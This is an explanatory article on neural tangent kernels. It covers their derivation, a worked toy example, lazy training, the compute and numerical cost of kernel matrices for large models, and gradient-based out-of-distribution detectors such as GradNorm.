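# Neural tangent kernels for detecting distribution shift, estimating uncertainty and analysing adversarial robustness, and why the evidence comes mostly from small models

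## What does a neural tangent kernel measure?

A neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that takes two inputs to a neural network and returns a number measuring how strongly a small training step on one input would change the network's output on the other. A neural network is a formula f(x) that uses a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input x, such as an image, into an output. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so adjusting them for one image also changes the outputs for all the others, a lot for some and hardly at all for most.

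*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel as a tool for theory. It proved that the kernel stops changing in very wide networks, which turns training into a problem with an exact solution. Researchers have since used the kernel to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, estimate the uncertainty of predictions, and study why tiny alterations to an image can fool a classifier. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) says this work has stayed with small models because the kernel takes so much computation. Another possible explanation is that the theory fits large, well-trained networks badly. Judging between the two is hard without knowing exactly what the kernel is and which of its properties hold only under special conditions.

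### One training step

For a network with a single output, the gradient at an input x, written ∇f(x), is the list of the output's slopes with respect to each parameter. Each slope is how fast f(x) changes as that parameter increases. A network with a million parameters has a gradient with a million entries. When people use the gradient to describe the input, they call it the input's tangent features.

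Now train on one example x′ whose right answer is y′, using the squared error ½(f(x′) − y′)². Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

change in parameters = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the output at any other input x changes by approximately the inner product of ∇f(x) with the change in parameters (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Substituting gives

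change in f(x) ≈ −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and K is the neural tangent kernel. The learning rate and the error at x′ set how hard the step pushes. The kernel sets how much of that push arrives at x. If K is positive, a step that raises the output at x′ raises it at x too; if K is zero, the step leaves x alone, at least to first order.

This derivation holds for any network with well-defined gradients, whatever its width and at any point in training, as long as the step is small. If the network has several outputs, such as a classifier with one score per class, the kernel has a small matrix of values for each pair of inputs instead of a single number. Classifiers also convert their scores into probabilities, which adds a factor. Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one training example on another into the similarity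 of the two (the kernel), the gap between the prediction and the right answer, and a normalisation term that comes from the conversion to probabilities. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, point out that the normalisation term is larger early in training, when the probabilities are still spread evenly, than at the end. With two classes, the probability curve has slope 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same kernel value changes a confident prediction far less. Ren's thesis also applies the decomposition to the fine-tuning of language models.

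Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) derive the same kernel in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, while looking for a measure of how similar two inputs are to a given network. Comparing outputs isn't enough, because two inputs can share an output for unrelated reasons. Instead, they take the parameter change that would raise the output at x by a small amount ε and calculate how much it changes the output at x′. The answer is ε K(x, x′)/K(x, x). If this is close to ε, the network can't easily treat the two inputs differently. Dividing K(x, x′) by the lengths of both gradients gives a correlation between −1 and 1, which was very rarely negative in their experiments.

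In a plain network, the gradient for a weight is the activity entering that weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the final output to the receiving unit. Two inputs therefore have a large kernel value when they activate the same units and those units affect the output in the same way.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Consider a network that takes one number and has two hidden units:

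f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x)

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, the input weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 and −1, and the output weights a₁ and a₂ are both 1. The network has no biases, which are constants that many networks add at each unit. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the network computes the absolute value of x.

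With the four slopes in the order w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂, the gradient is (x, 0, x, 0) for a positive input and (0, x, 0, −x) for a negative one. Two inputs of the same sign have K(x, x′) = 2xx′, half from the input weights and half from the output weights. Two inputs of opposite sign have K = 0, because no parameter has a nonzero slope for both.

| K(x, x′) | x′ = 1 | x′ = 2 | x′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
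| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| x = −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

We can check the table by training for one step on the input 1, with right answer 2 and learning rate 0.01. The current output is 1, so the error is −1, and the step adds 0.01 to both w₁ and a₁. For positive inputs the network now computes 1.01 × 1.01 × x, or 1.0201x. The output at 2 rises by 0.0402, from 2 to 2.0402, while the kernel predicts a rise of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The remaining 0.0002 is the second-order part that the derivation dropped. The output at −1 does not change.

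The kernel value between 1 and 2 is larger than the value between 1 and itself, which is odd for a measure of similarity. This happens because the raw kernel depends on the size of the gradients as well as on how alike they are. Dividing by the gradients' sizes gives the correlation, 4/√(2 × 8) = 1, which treats 1 and 2 as the same input, and likewise 1 and 300. This is partly an artefact of leaving out the biases. Charpiat and colleagues prove that in an ordinary network a correlation of 1 forces the two outputs to be equal. Adding an output bias would be enough to prevent the toy network's behaviour, because it adds the same entry of 1 to every gradient. In real networks too, though, similarity depends on the network's parameters and architecture as well as on the inputs. That is why the toy network's kernel rates 300 as more similar to 1 than −1 is, even though −1 is much closer to 1 on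 the number line.

### The kernel of a real network and the kernel of an infinite one

An empirical NTK is the kernel computed from a finite network's gradients at its current parameter values. It is random at initialization because the parameters are, and it changes as they change. In the toy network, the kernel between positive inputs x and x′ is (a₁² + w₁²)xx′. If training continues until the output for input 1 reaches 2, a₁ and w₁ both rise from 1 to √2, and the kernel doubles from 2xx′ to 4xx′.

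Jacot and colleagues showed that this randomness and movement disappear in fully connected networks as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, provided the weights in each layer are scaled by one over the square root of its width. The kernel at the start of training then converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial parameters. They also proved, in their second theorem, that the kernel stays at that function throughout training. This function is the infinite-width NTK, and it can be computed from a formula, without a network.

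*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives the kernel for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in which only the input weights learn. For inputs of length 1, it is c(π − arccos c)/2π, where c is the inner product of the two inputs. The kernel is 1/2 for an input paired with itself, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 for inputs pointing in opposite directions, as in the toy network.

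Jacot and colleagues compared networks of width 500 and 10,000, with ten random starts each. The wider networks' kernels varied less between starts and hardly changed over 200 training steps, while the narrower networks' kernels visibly grew. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of width in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. The change in the empirical kernel during training shrank roughly as one over the width. The distance between the empirical kernel at the start and the infinite-width kernel shrinks more slowly, as one over the square root of the width. So a finite network's own kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width formula did.

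*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) notes that the infinite-width kernel does not depend on the parameters, so it cannot reflect anything a network learns. The empirical kernel of a trained network does reflect the training. However, methods that use the empirical kernel often rely on theorems about the infinite-width kernel, without a guarantee that those theorems still roughly apply.

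### Linearised networks and lazy training

A constant kernel amounts to the claim that a simpler model can stand in for the network. Lee and colleagues write this linearised network as

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ stands for the parameters and the subscript 0 marks their values at the start. It is the first-order approximation of the network around those values. The word "linear" can mislead here. The model is linear in the parameters, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, stress that it is generally not linear in the input, since the gradients can depend on x in as complicated a way as the network itself.

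In the toy network, the linearised output at 1 is 1 plus the changes in w₁ and a₁. It reaches 2 when both parameters rise by 0.5. With those values, the real network outputs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The two models agree at the initial parameters and diverge as the parameters change.

Chizat and colleagues coined the term lazy training for when a network fits its data while its parameters barely move, so that it behaves like its linearisation throughout training. Earlier work had linked this to very large numbers of parameters. Chizat and colleagues argue that the cause is scaling, which is often implicit in how people set up and initialise the network. They argue that essentially any parametric model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is then multiplied by a large enough factor.

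For example, we can subtract the toy network's initial output, so that it starts from zero everywhere, and multiply the result by 100. To raise the output for an input of 1 by one unit, a₁w₁ then only has to increase from 1 to 1.01, which increases the kernel by 1%. Without the factor of 100, the kernel grew by 100%. The network still has only two hidden units, so width did not cause the difference.

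Wide networks do train lazily under the usual scaling. Lee and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between a network and its linearisation stays within a bound throughout training, and that this bound shrinks as one over the square root of the width. They also found close agreement between the two in an experiment with a wide residual network (a common design for image recognition). It had 1,024 channels per layer and was trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The gap grew with the size of the data set, though, and widening the network reduced it.

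The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the network's internal representation of the inputs changes substantially and the kernel changes with it. Feature learning can also occur at infinite width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* describes other infinite-width limits in which networks are not lazy and can do better than lazy ones. Much of the success of deep learning probably depends on feature learning. When Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11 image classifier lazily on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.7% under ordinary training.

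### Which patterns the network fits first

Laziness buys an exact solution. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their right answers and K(X, X) for the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. If the kernel stays constant and the loss is squared error, the prediction at any input x after training for a time t is

fₜ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(X, X)t)) Y

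in the compact form that Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use. (I is the identity matrix, and the exponential is that of a matrix.) Strictly, this is the average over random starts. Any single network adds a term that depends on its initial output, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, recall that the predictions of networks trained from different starts follow a Gaussian distribution in this setting.

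The bracket on the right starts at zero and approaches the identity during training, so it controls how much of each training answer the network has fitted so far. In the limit, the expression becomes K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts with a weighted combination of the training answers, where the kernel sets the weights. An infinitely wide network trained to convergence is therefore, on average, doing kernel regression with its NTK.

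Each eigenvector of the Gram matrix is a pattern of values across the training set, with an eigenvalue λ. The part of the error along that eigenvector shrinks as e^(−ηλt), independently of the error along the others, so the network fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

The table for inputs 1, 2 and −1 has eigenvalues 10, 2 and 0. The first belongs to the pattern (1, 2, 0), in which the outputs grow in proportion to the positive inputs. The second belongs to (0, 0, 1), which is the output at −1 alone. When ηt reaches 0.2, about 14% of the error along the first pattern remains, and about 67% along the second. Error along the third pattern, (2, −1, 0), never shrinks, because this network can only multiply positive inputs by a single constant, so its output at 2 is always twice its output at 1. (With a zero eigenvalue, the inverse in the formula does not exist, so it is replaced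 by a pseudoinverse that ignores the zero direction.) Jacot and colleagues prove that the infinite-width kernel has no zero eigenvalues when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer.

The eigenvalues fall off steeply on real data. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457, a second of 0.00108 and a third of 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant, so such a network learns the overall level about forty times faster than it learns any difference between digits.

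Arora and colleagues used the same idea to explain why networks take longer to memorise randomly shuffled labels than to learn the true ones. Working with two classes at a time from the digits and from CIFAR, they computed how much of each set of labels lies along each eigenvector. The true labels lined up with the top eigenvectors much better than the random ones did, and networks learned them faster, as the formula predicts.

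### From side effects to warning signs

There are fairly direct reasons to hope that such a measure would expose inputs on which a network is unreliable. If a new input has kernel values near zero with everything in the training set, training has barely changed the output there. For example, a toy network trained only on positive numbers gives almost the same output at −1 as it did before training. To estimate uncertainty, Charpiat and colleagues suggest asking how much a prediction could have been changed during training without disturbing the other examples. An input with few neighbours under the kernel leaves a lot of room for such a change. Wilson and colleagues instead treat the kernel as the covariance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a variance as well as a prediction at every input. To study fragility, one can use the slope of the closed-form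 prediction with respect to the input to calculate which small change to an image would move the output most. Tsilivis and Kempe find that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues tend to be the ones that survive such changes. However, the measure can miss unfamiliar inputs, since training the toy network on the single input 1 would make 300 look perfectly familiar.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a single input comes from a source other than that of the training data. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and researchers mostly report its performance using two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar input, meaning one from the same source as the training data. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector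 has an AUROC of 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

Detectors with the same AUROC can have different FPR95s. If a detector ranks 80% of OOD inputs above every familiar input and gives the other 20% scores distributed like those of familiar inputs, its AUROC is 0.9 and its FPR95 is 19%. A detector whose scores for familiar and OOD inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 0.9, but its FPR95 is then 43%.

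## Why is the kernel so expensive, and which uses need all of it?

In February 2026, Mahowald and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory claimed that the computation required has kept work with the kernel to small models. In support, they cite *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) on distribution shift, Wilson and colleagues on uncertainty, and Tsilivis and Kempe on robustness. They reason that computing the kernel soon becomes intractable because the time it takes grows with the number of parameters and with the square of the data set's size.

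This is true of the full Gram matrix, but only one of the three papers, Tsilivis and Kempe's, starts from a prediction formula that contains the matrix's inverse. Huang and colleagues don't compare pairs of inputs, and Wilson and colleagues approximate the result of the matrix calculation without building the matrix.

### What the full matrix costs

For a network with P parameters and a single output, each entry of the Gram matrix is the inner product of two gradients, which takes P multiplications and about as many additions. With n training inputs, the matrix has n² entries, but it is symmetric, so only about half of them need to be computed. Filling the matrix therefore takes about n²P operations. Storing it takes n² numbers, and a program that keeps all the gradients while it works also has to store nP numbers.

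A classifier with C outputs has C gradients for every input, so its kernel matrix for n inputs has nC rows and columns. The matrix is C² times larger than with a single output and takes C² times as much work to fill, while the gradients take C times as much memory. Kernel regression and Gaussian processes also require inverting the matrix, or at least solving a linear system with it. Standard exact methods take about (nC)³/3 operations, which *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) calls prohibitive when there are many classes.

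Mahowald and colleagues' example is ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They count at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 1.69 × 10¹² matrix entries. Those figures are for one output. The table below extends them to all 1,000 and converts operations into time at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the peak rate of one recent data-centre chip in 16-bit arithmetic. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and an exabyte is a million.)

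| | One output | All 1,000 outputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the matrix | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 12 hours | 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 1,300 years |
| Storing the matrix, at 8 bytes a number | 14 terabytes | 14 exabytes |
| Storing the gradients, at 4 bytes a number | 130 terabytes | 130 petabytes |
| Exact solve | 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, 12 minutes | 7 × 10²⁶ operations, 23,000 years |

Computing the one-output matrix is feasible, though filling it takes about fifteen times as much arithmetic as training the network for the usual 90 passes through the data. But in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) put the size of the joint matrix at 13.1 exabytes, about ten times the storage capacity of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Even for MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they put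 it at 2.9 terabytes.

The joint matrix has 1.3 billion rows, but each row comes from a gradient with 25 million entries, so at most 25 million of its eigenvalues can be nonzero. It therefore has no inverse, and a matrix with one row per parameter would have the same nonzero eigenvalues and take up far less space.

Mahowald and colleagues avoid the joint matrix by building a separate kernel for each class. This takes 1,000 times as much compute as the kernel for one output, instead of a million times as much, which comes to 16 months on one chip or half a day on a thousand. However, separate kernels leave out how a training step on one class's score changes the scores of the other classes.

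### Which cost binds first

In the one-output case, a program can recompute the gradients instead of storing all 130 terabytes of them, which is far more than any chip's memory. It holds the gradients of 500 images, which take up about 50 gigabytes, then goes through the rest of the data set, computing each gradient again and taking its inner product with all 500. For ResNet-50, one gradient takes about as much work as 500 inner products, so recomputing roughly doubles the total, to about a day. The exact solve adds little work here. In theory, it takes less computation than filling the matrix as long as the matrix has fewer rows than about three times the number of parameters.

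The times in the table are lower limits, and for the exact solve they may be far too low. Ameli and colleagues carried out the joint calculation on a smaller data set. They computed the exact matrix for a ResNet-50 with all ten outputs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which gives 500,000 rows. As far as they know, nobody had computed a full empirical NTK for a data set of this size before. They then calculated the matrix's log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which statisticians use to compare models. This took 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would have finished in 42 seconds, but it ran for 8.8 days at an estimated cost of $364. The difference presumably comes from 64-bit arithmetic and from moving pieces of a two-terabyte matrix between disk and memory.

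### A language model with seven billion parameters

A single gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes a number, as much as the model itself. Suppose we want the kernel for 10,000 texts of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, with one output per text, such as the log-probability of the whole text. The inner products take 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 12 minutes at the same rate as before. But the gradients take up 140 terabytes, and a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only five of them. We would have to recompute the others for each group of five, which would take more than two days in total. That is about 300 times as long as the inner products take, whereas for the image classifier the two steps took about the same time.

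The number of outputs is an even bigger problem. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, say 100,000. At one position in one text, the gradients of all these outputs fill 1.4 petabytes, and comparing two positions produces 10 billion kernel values. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) calculates that even a smaller case with 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs needs 40,000 gigabytes.

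Many calculations with the exact kernel can be done without storing all the gradients or building the full matrix. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the exact kernel is infeasible for language models because it requires constructing and storing all the gradients.

### Exact ways to do less work

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) gives two more efficient ways to compute exactly the same kernel. One of them, structured derivatives, relies on each weight's gradient in a plain layer being an activity times a sensitivity. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is therefore the inner product of their activities times that of their sensitivities. For a layer with 1,000 units on each side, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.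 The saving is smaller for a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum over positions.

In tests on fully connected networks, structured derivatives used less memory than other methods, which let Novak and colleagues handle models up to 64 times larger. They also computed the full 1,000 × 1,000 block of kernel values between two ImageNet images for several architectures, including residual networks and vision transformers. Earlier work on such models had used only one output or the sum of all outputs. But computing each block faster doesn't reduce the number of image pairs, and the complete ImageNet matrix still takes up 14 exabytes.

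Many calculations use the Gram matrix only to multiply a list of numbers v, with one number for each output at each training input. A program can compute this kernel-vector product in two steps, without building the matrix. It first adds up all the gradients, weighted by v, which takes one ordinary backward pass over the data and leaves a single list of P numbers. It then calculates how much every output would change if the parameters moved in the direction of that list. Together, these steps are the same calculation as the single training step that defined the kernel, applied to the whole data set at once with v in place of the errors.

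These two steps give the exact product without forming the matrix. Novak and colleagues estimate that the second step takes about three times as much computation as running the network forwards. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two steps together take roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about a minute at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is about the same for all 1,000 outputs jointly as for one, because the backward pass combines the outputs before it reaches most of the parameters. The factor of a million in the table therefore comes from writing out the joint matrix, which calculations based on products don't need to do.

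Researchers have begun to use such products on language models. Lin finds the top k eigenvectors of the kernel with 2k products, and applies the method to Gemma-3-270M, which has 270 million parameters. Lin also avoids calculating the kernel over the whole vocabulary. A language model calculates its scores by multiplying its last hidden layer by a fixed matrix, so the kernel of the scores follows exactly from the kernel of the hidden layer, for all the parameters below that matrix. With 4,096 hidden units and a vocabulary of 100,000, each pair of positions needs 17 million values instead of 10 billion.

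*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) reports similar matrix-free calculations on Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. *Spectral Reach* (2026) also derives quantities from the kernel without forming it. A large vocabulary increases the computation this requires, so the method averages over random combinations of outputs. All three papers study how models learn or what they represent, but they show that by 2026 the amount of computation no longer made it impossible to use the kernel on models of this size.

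### What each use needs

Different uses need different parts of the kernel. In the table, x is a new input, X is the training set, and the computational requirements are for one output.

| What the method needs | What it is for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient at x | Scoring how unusual x is from the size of the gradient, as Huang and colleagues do | One backward pass, possibly through the last layer only |
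| K(x, x) | Measuring how far a small parameter change can move the output at x | One backward pass |
| K(x, X) | Finding the training inputs that most affect the output at x | n inner products, plus stored or recomputed gradients |
| K(X, X) and its inverse | Kernel regression and Gaussian-process error bars | n²P to fill and n³/3 to solve, or repeated kernel-vector products |
| Derivatives of K(x, X) with respect to x | Finding the change to an image that most moves the kernel's prediction, as Tsilivis and Kempe do | One solve in advance, then one pass through the gradient calculation for each image |

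The last two rows are cheaper in some cases than they look. In kernel regression, every kernel value behind a prediction at x is an inner product with the same gradient ∇f(x), so we can add up the training gradients first:

Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · w, where w = Σ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Solving the linear system once gives the weights αᵢ, and after that the whole training set reduces to w, a single list of P numbers that is the parameter change of a trained linearised network. Finding the image change that most affects this prediction means differentiating ∇f(x) · w with respect to x, which involves neither n nor the Gram matrix. The same shortcut works for the average kernel value between x and the training set, where all the weights are equal.

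Error bars can't be computed from a single list of weights that works for every input. The variance of a Gaussian process at x is K(x, x) minus a term that measures how much the training data reduce the uncertainty at x. That term is also a weighted sum of kernel values, but its weights depend on x, so each new input requires solving a new linear system unless the inverse of the kernel matrix is already stored. This makes exact error bars the most demanding of the three uses. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by training several linearised networks from different starting points and measuring how much they disagree. Each network supplies a list like w, and one pass through the data takes only slightly more computation than in ordinary training.

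The argument that the kernel takes too much compute applies more to some of the three papers than to others. It has some force for Tsilivis and Kempe, who need at least one solve. It does not apply to Huang and colleagues, who tested their score on ImageNet with a ResNetv2-101. That network has about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 that Mahowald and colleagues use in their own experiments, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All of these networks are tiny next to current language models, and in that sense the work has stayed with small models. But the compute needed for the Gram matrix can't be the reason for a score that takes one backward pass per input.

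### The separate cost of infinite width

The infinite-width kernel has no parameters to store, and in networks with an ordinary final layer it is the same for every output, so one n × n matrix covers all the classes. The amount of computation depends instead on the architecture. In a fully connected network, each entry takes a short calculation per layer. A convolutional network that averages over positions needs much more computation, because each entry requires calculations for every pair of positions, one from each image. Two images of 32 × 32 pixels have 1,024 positions each, which makes about a million pairs, and two images at ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels have 2.5 billion pairs.

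Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, report that one such kernel takes around 300 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10, while a simple standard kernel takes less than a minute but has an error rate of around 40% rather than 10%. By spreading the work over many machines, they reached 5 million small images, with a matrix that took up about 100 terabytes of disk. ImageNet has fewer images, but at full resolution each matrix entry takes 2,401 times as much computation as for CIFAR-10. Scaling up the CIFAR-10 figure gives more than 300 million GPU hours. The closest they came to ImageNet was Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. They reached 44.7% accuracy on it, close to that of ordinary networks trained without data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals).

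The computation needed for the empirical kernel grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Novak and colleagues compared it with the infinite-width kernel for a 20-layer convolutional network on pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The infinite-width kernel took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds per entry, while the empirical kernel, at 128 channels per layer, took at most 0.000014 seconds. They add that many common components, including standard attention and max-pooling, have no closed-form infinite-width kernel.

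Davidovich and Ringel (2026) show in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* that random sampling can estimate an infinite-width transformer's predictor using compute that grows with the cube of the text's length, compared with the square for an ordinary transformer. Researchers who use infinite-width kernels of this kind therefore have a reason, unrelated to parameter count, to stay with small images and short texts.

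### Small eigenvalues

Even after the kernel matrix has been computed, it may be hard to invert accurately. Inverting a matrix means dividing by its eigenvalues, so errors in the smallest ones affect the result most. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures how sensitive the inverse is to errors. Ameli and colleagues find condition numbers above 10¹² in their kernel matrices. By their rule of thumb, rounding causes significant errors above about 10³ in 16-bit arithmetic, 10⁶ in 32-bit and 10¹⁵ in 64-bit. Condition numbers this large rule out the fast 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

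They illustrate the problem with two inputs whose gradients are almost equal. If the gradients are (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0), the Gram matrix should contain 1.00000001 once and 1 three times. A 32-bit number can't hold that many digits, so all four entries become 1. The two inputs are then indistinguishable, and the matrix has no inverse. Working with the gradients directly would be safer, but storing them for their CIFAR-10 network would take hundreds of terabytes. They also found that converting a kernel matrix from 64 to 32 bits can turn small eigenvalues negative, which is impossible for a true Gram matrix and makes the standard solving method fail.

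The same difficulty affects methods that use only kernel-vector products. The usual one for solving a linear system is conjugate gradients, which takes one product per step. The standard bound on the number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number. At a condition number of 10¹², the bound is on the order of a million steps, and at a minute each, the ImageNet calculation would take about two years.

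In practice people use preconditioning, which first transforms the system into one with a smaller condition number. Adlam and colleagues solved their system of 5 million examples this way. They found the preconditioner critical but still needed high-precision arithmetic on ordinary processors. Products may not be enough for quantities that depend heavily on the smallest eigenvalues. When Ameli and colleagues used them to estimate the log-determinant of their CIFAR-10 matrix, the estimate took 1.8 days and was off by 55%.

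The simplest remedy is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of the matrix. This raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount, which keeps the smallest away from zero. Mahowald and colleagues use 10⁻⁴ in their kernel regression, which effectively removes patterns with much smaller eigenvalues. These patterns may matter little for predictions, since the true labels mostly line up with the top eigenvectors. But in a Gaussian process, the constant represents label noise and affects how much uncertainty remains at the training inputs, so changing it to make the calculation stable also changes the error bars.

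## How can gradients show that an input is unlike the training data?

Flagging an unfamiliar input requires computing much less of the kernel than calculating an exact error bar for a prediction. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published four detectors with some connection to the NTK, none of which builds the Gram matrix of the training set. GradNorm measures the size of a single gradient. Feature Space Singularity measures how far training has moved an input's internal representation. GradPCA compares the direction of an input's gradient with the gradients of the training classes. TULiP estimates how much a disturbance during training would have changed the prediction. All four have results on training sets of more than a million images. Researchers mainly disagree about whether gradients provide any information that a network's outputs and internal activity do not.

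### The size of one gradient

A classifier tends to spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues built GradNorm on this tendency. It works on a network that someone has already trained, and it needs no labels and no examples of OOD inputs. For each image, the method goes through four steps:

1. Run the network and read off the probability p_c of each of the C classes.
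2. Measure how far these probabilities are from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Compute the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights of the last layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

A high total means that the image is probably familiar. The target here is an even spread across the classes, and the network's predictions for familiar images tend to be confident, so they are further from that target and produce larger gradients. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target instead, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, and the two groups overlapped far more.

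The gradient has a simple form. The last layer multiplies a list of features h by its weights to get one score per class. The divergence changes with the score for class c at the rate p_c − 1/C, so the gradient for the weight between feature i and class c is hᵢ(p_c − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values gives

GradNorm(x) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|)

Suppose there are four classes. An image whose features add up to 100 and whose probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 100 × 1.44 = 144. An image whose features add up to 60 and whose probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% scores 60 × 0.30 = 18. The network produces the features and probabilities when it classifies the image, so a program can compute GradNorm without computing any gradient.

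The main test used a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The OOD images showed plants and animals, scenes and textures from categories that ImageNet lacks. Averaged over four OOD sets, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.863 and an FPR95 of 54.7%. The next best detector, the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores), had 0.827 and 71.0%. The usual baseline, the largest class probability, had 0.793 and 77.0%. GradNorm's feature term alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and its probability term alone 0.817, so multiplying them helped.

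GradNorm is only loosely related to the NTK, because it adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and that sum does not correspond to a kernel value. The last-layer kernel, also called the conjugate kernel, uses only the gradients of the final layer, and its value K(x, x) is the sum of the squared features. A score based on this kernel would use the ordinary length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Huang and colleagues tested that version and got an AUROC of 0.790 and an FPR95 of 76.8%, almost exactly the same as using the largest class probability as the score. GradNorm's advantage came from adding up absolute values instead.

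Using the gradients of all the parameters made the detector worse, lowering the AUROC to 0.811. Using only those of the first block of layers gave 0.764. Larger networks did not help either. Within one family of networks, the AUROC was 0.846 for a 101-layer network of standard width and 0.789 for one three times as wide. The wider network has about 390 million parameters, and the computation was still practical at that size.

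### Does the gradient add anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the gradient is unnecessary, because GradNorm is just a feature term times a probability term. On six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906, while its probability term alone averaged 0.935. They then repeated the ImageNet test with Huang and colleagues' network. Replacing the probability term with the energy score raised the average from 0.864 to 0.879 and improved the result on all four OOD sets. Adding up the features differently raised the average to 0.917, but they chose that setting on the test data and say the comparison is not exactly fair.

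Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for why gradients might work. According to this explanation, most of a deep network extracts features, so an input that requires new features should produce large gradients throughout the network. GradNorm is a weak test of this, because a network could learn to give every class equal probability for a single image without learning anything about images in general. They therefore designed a score whose loss also includes one training example from each class, so that the network can lower the loss only by learning a real mapping from images to classes. If the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should have detected unfamiliar inputs better than gradients from the last layer. Instead, the whole network's gradients had an average AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer's.

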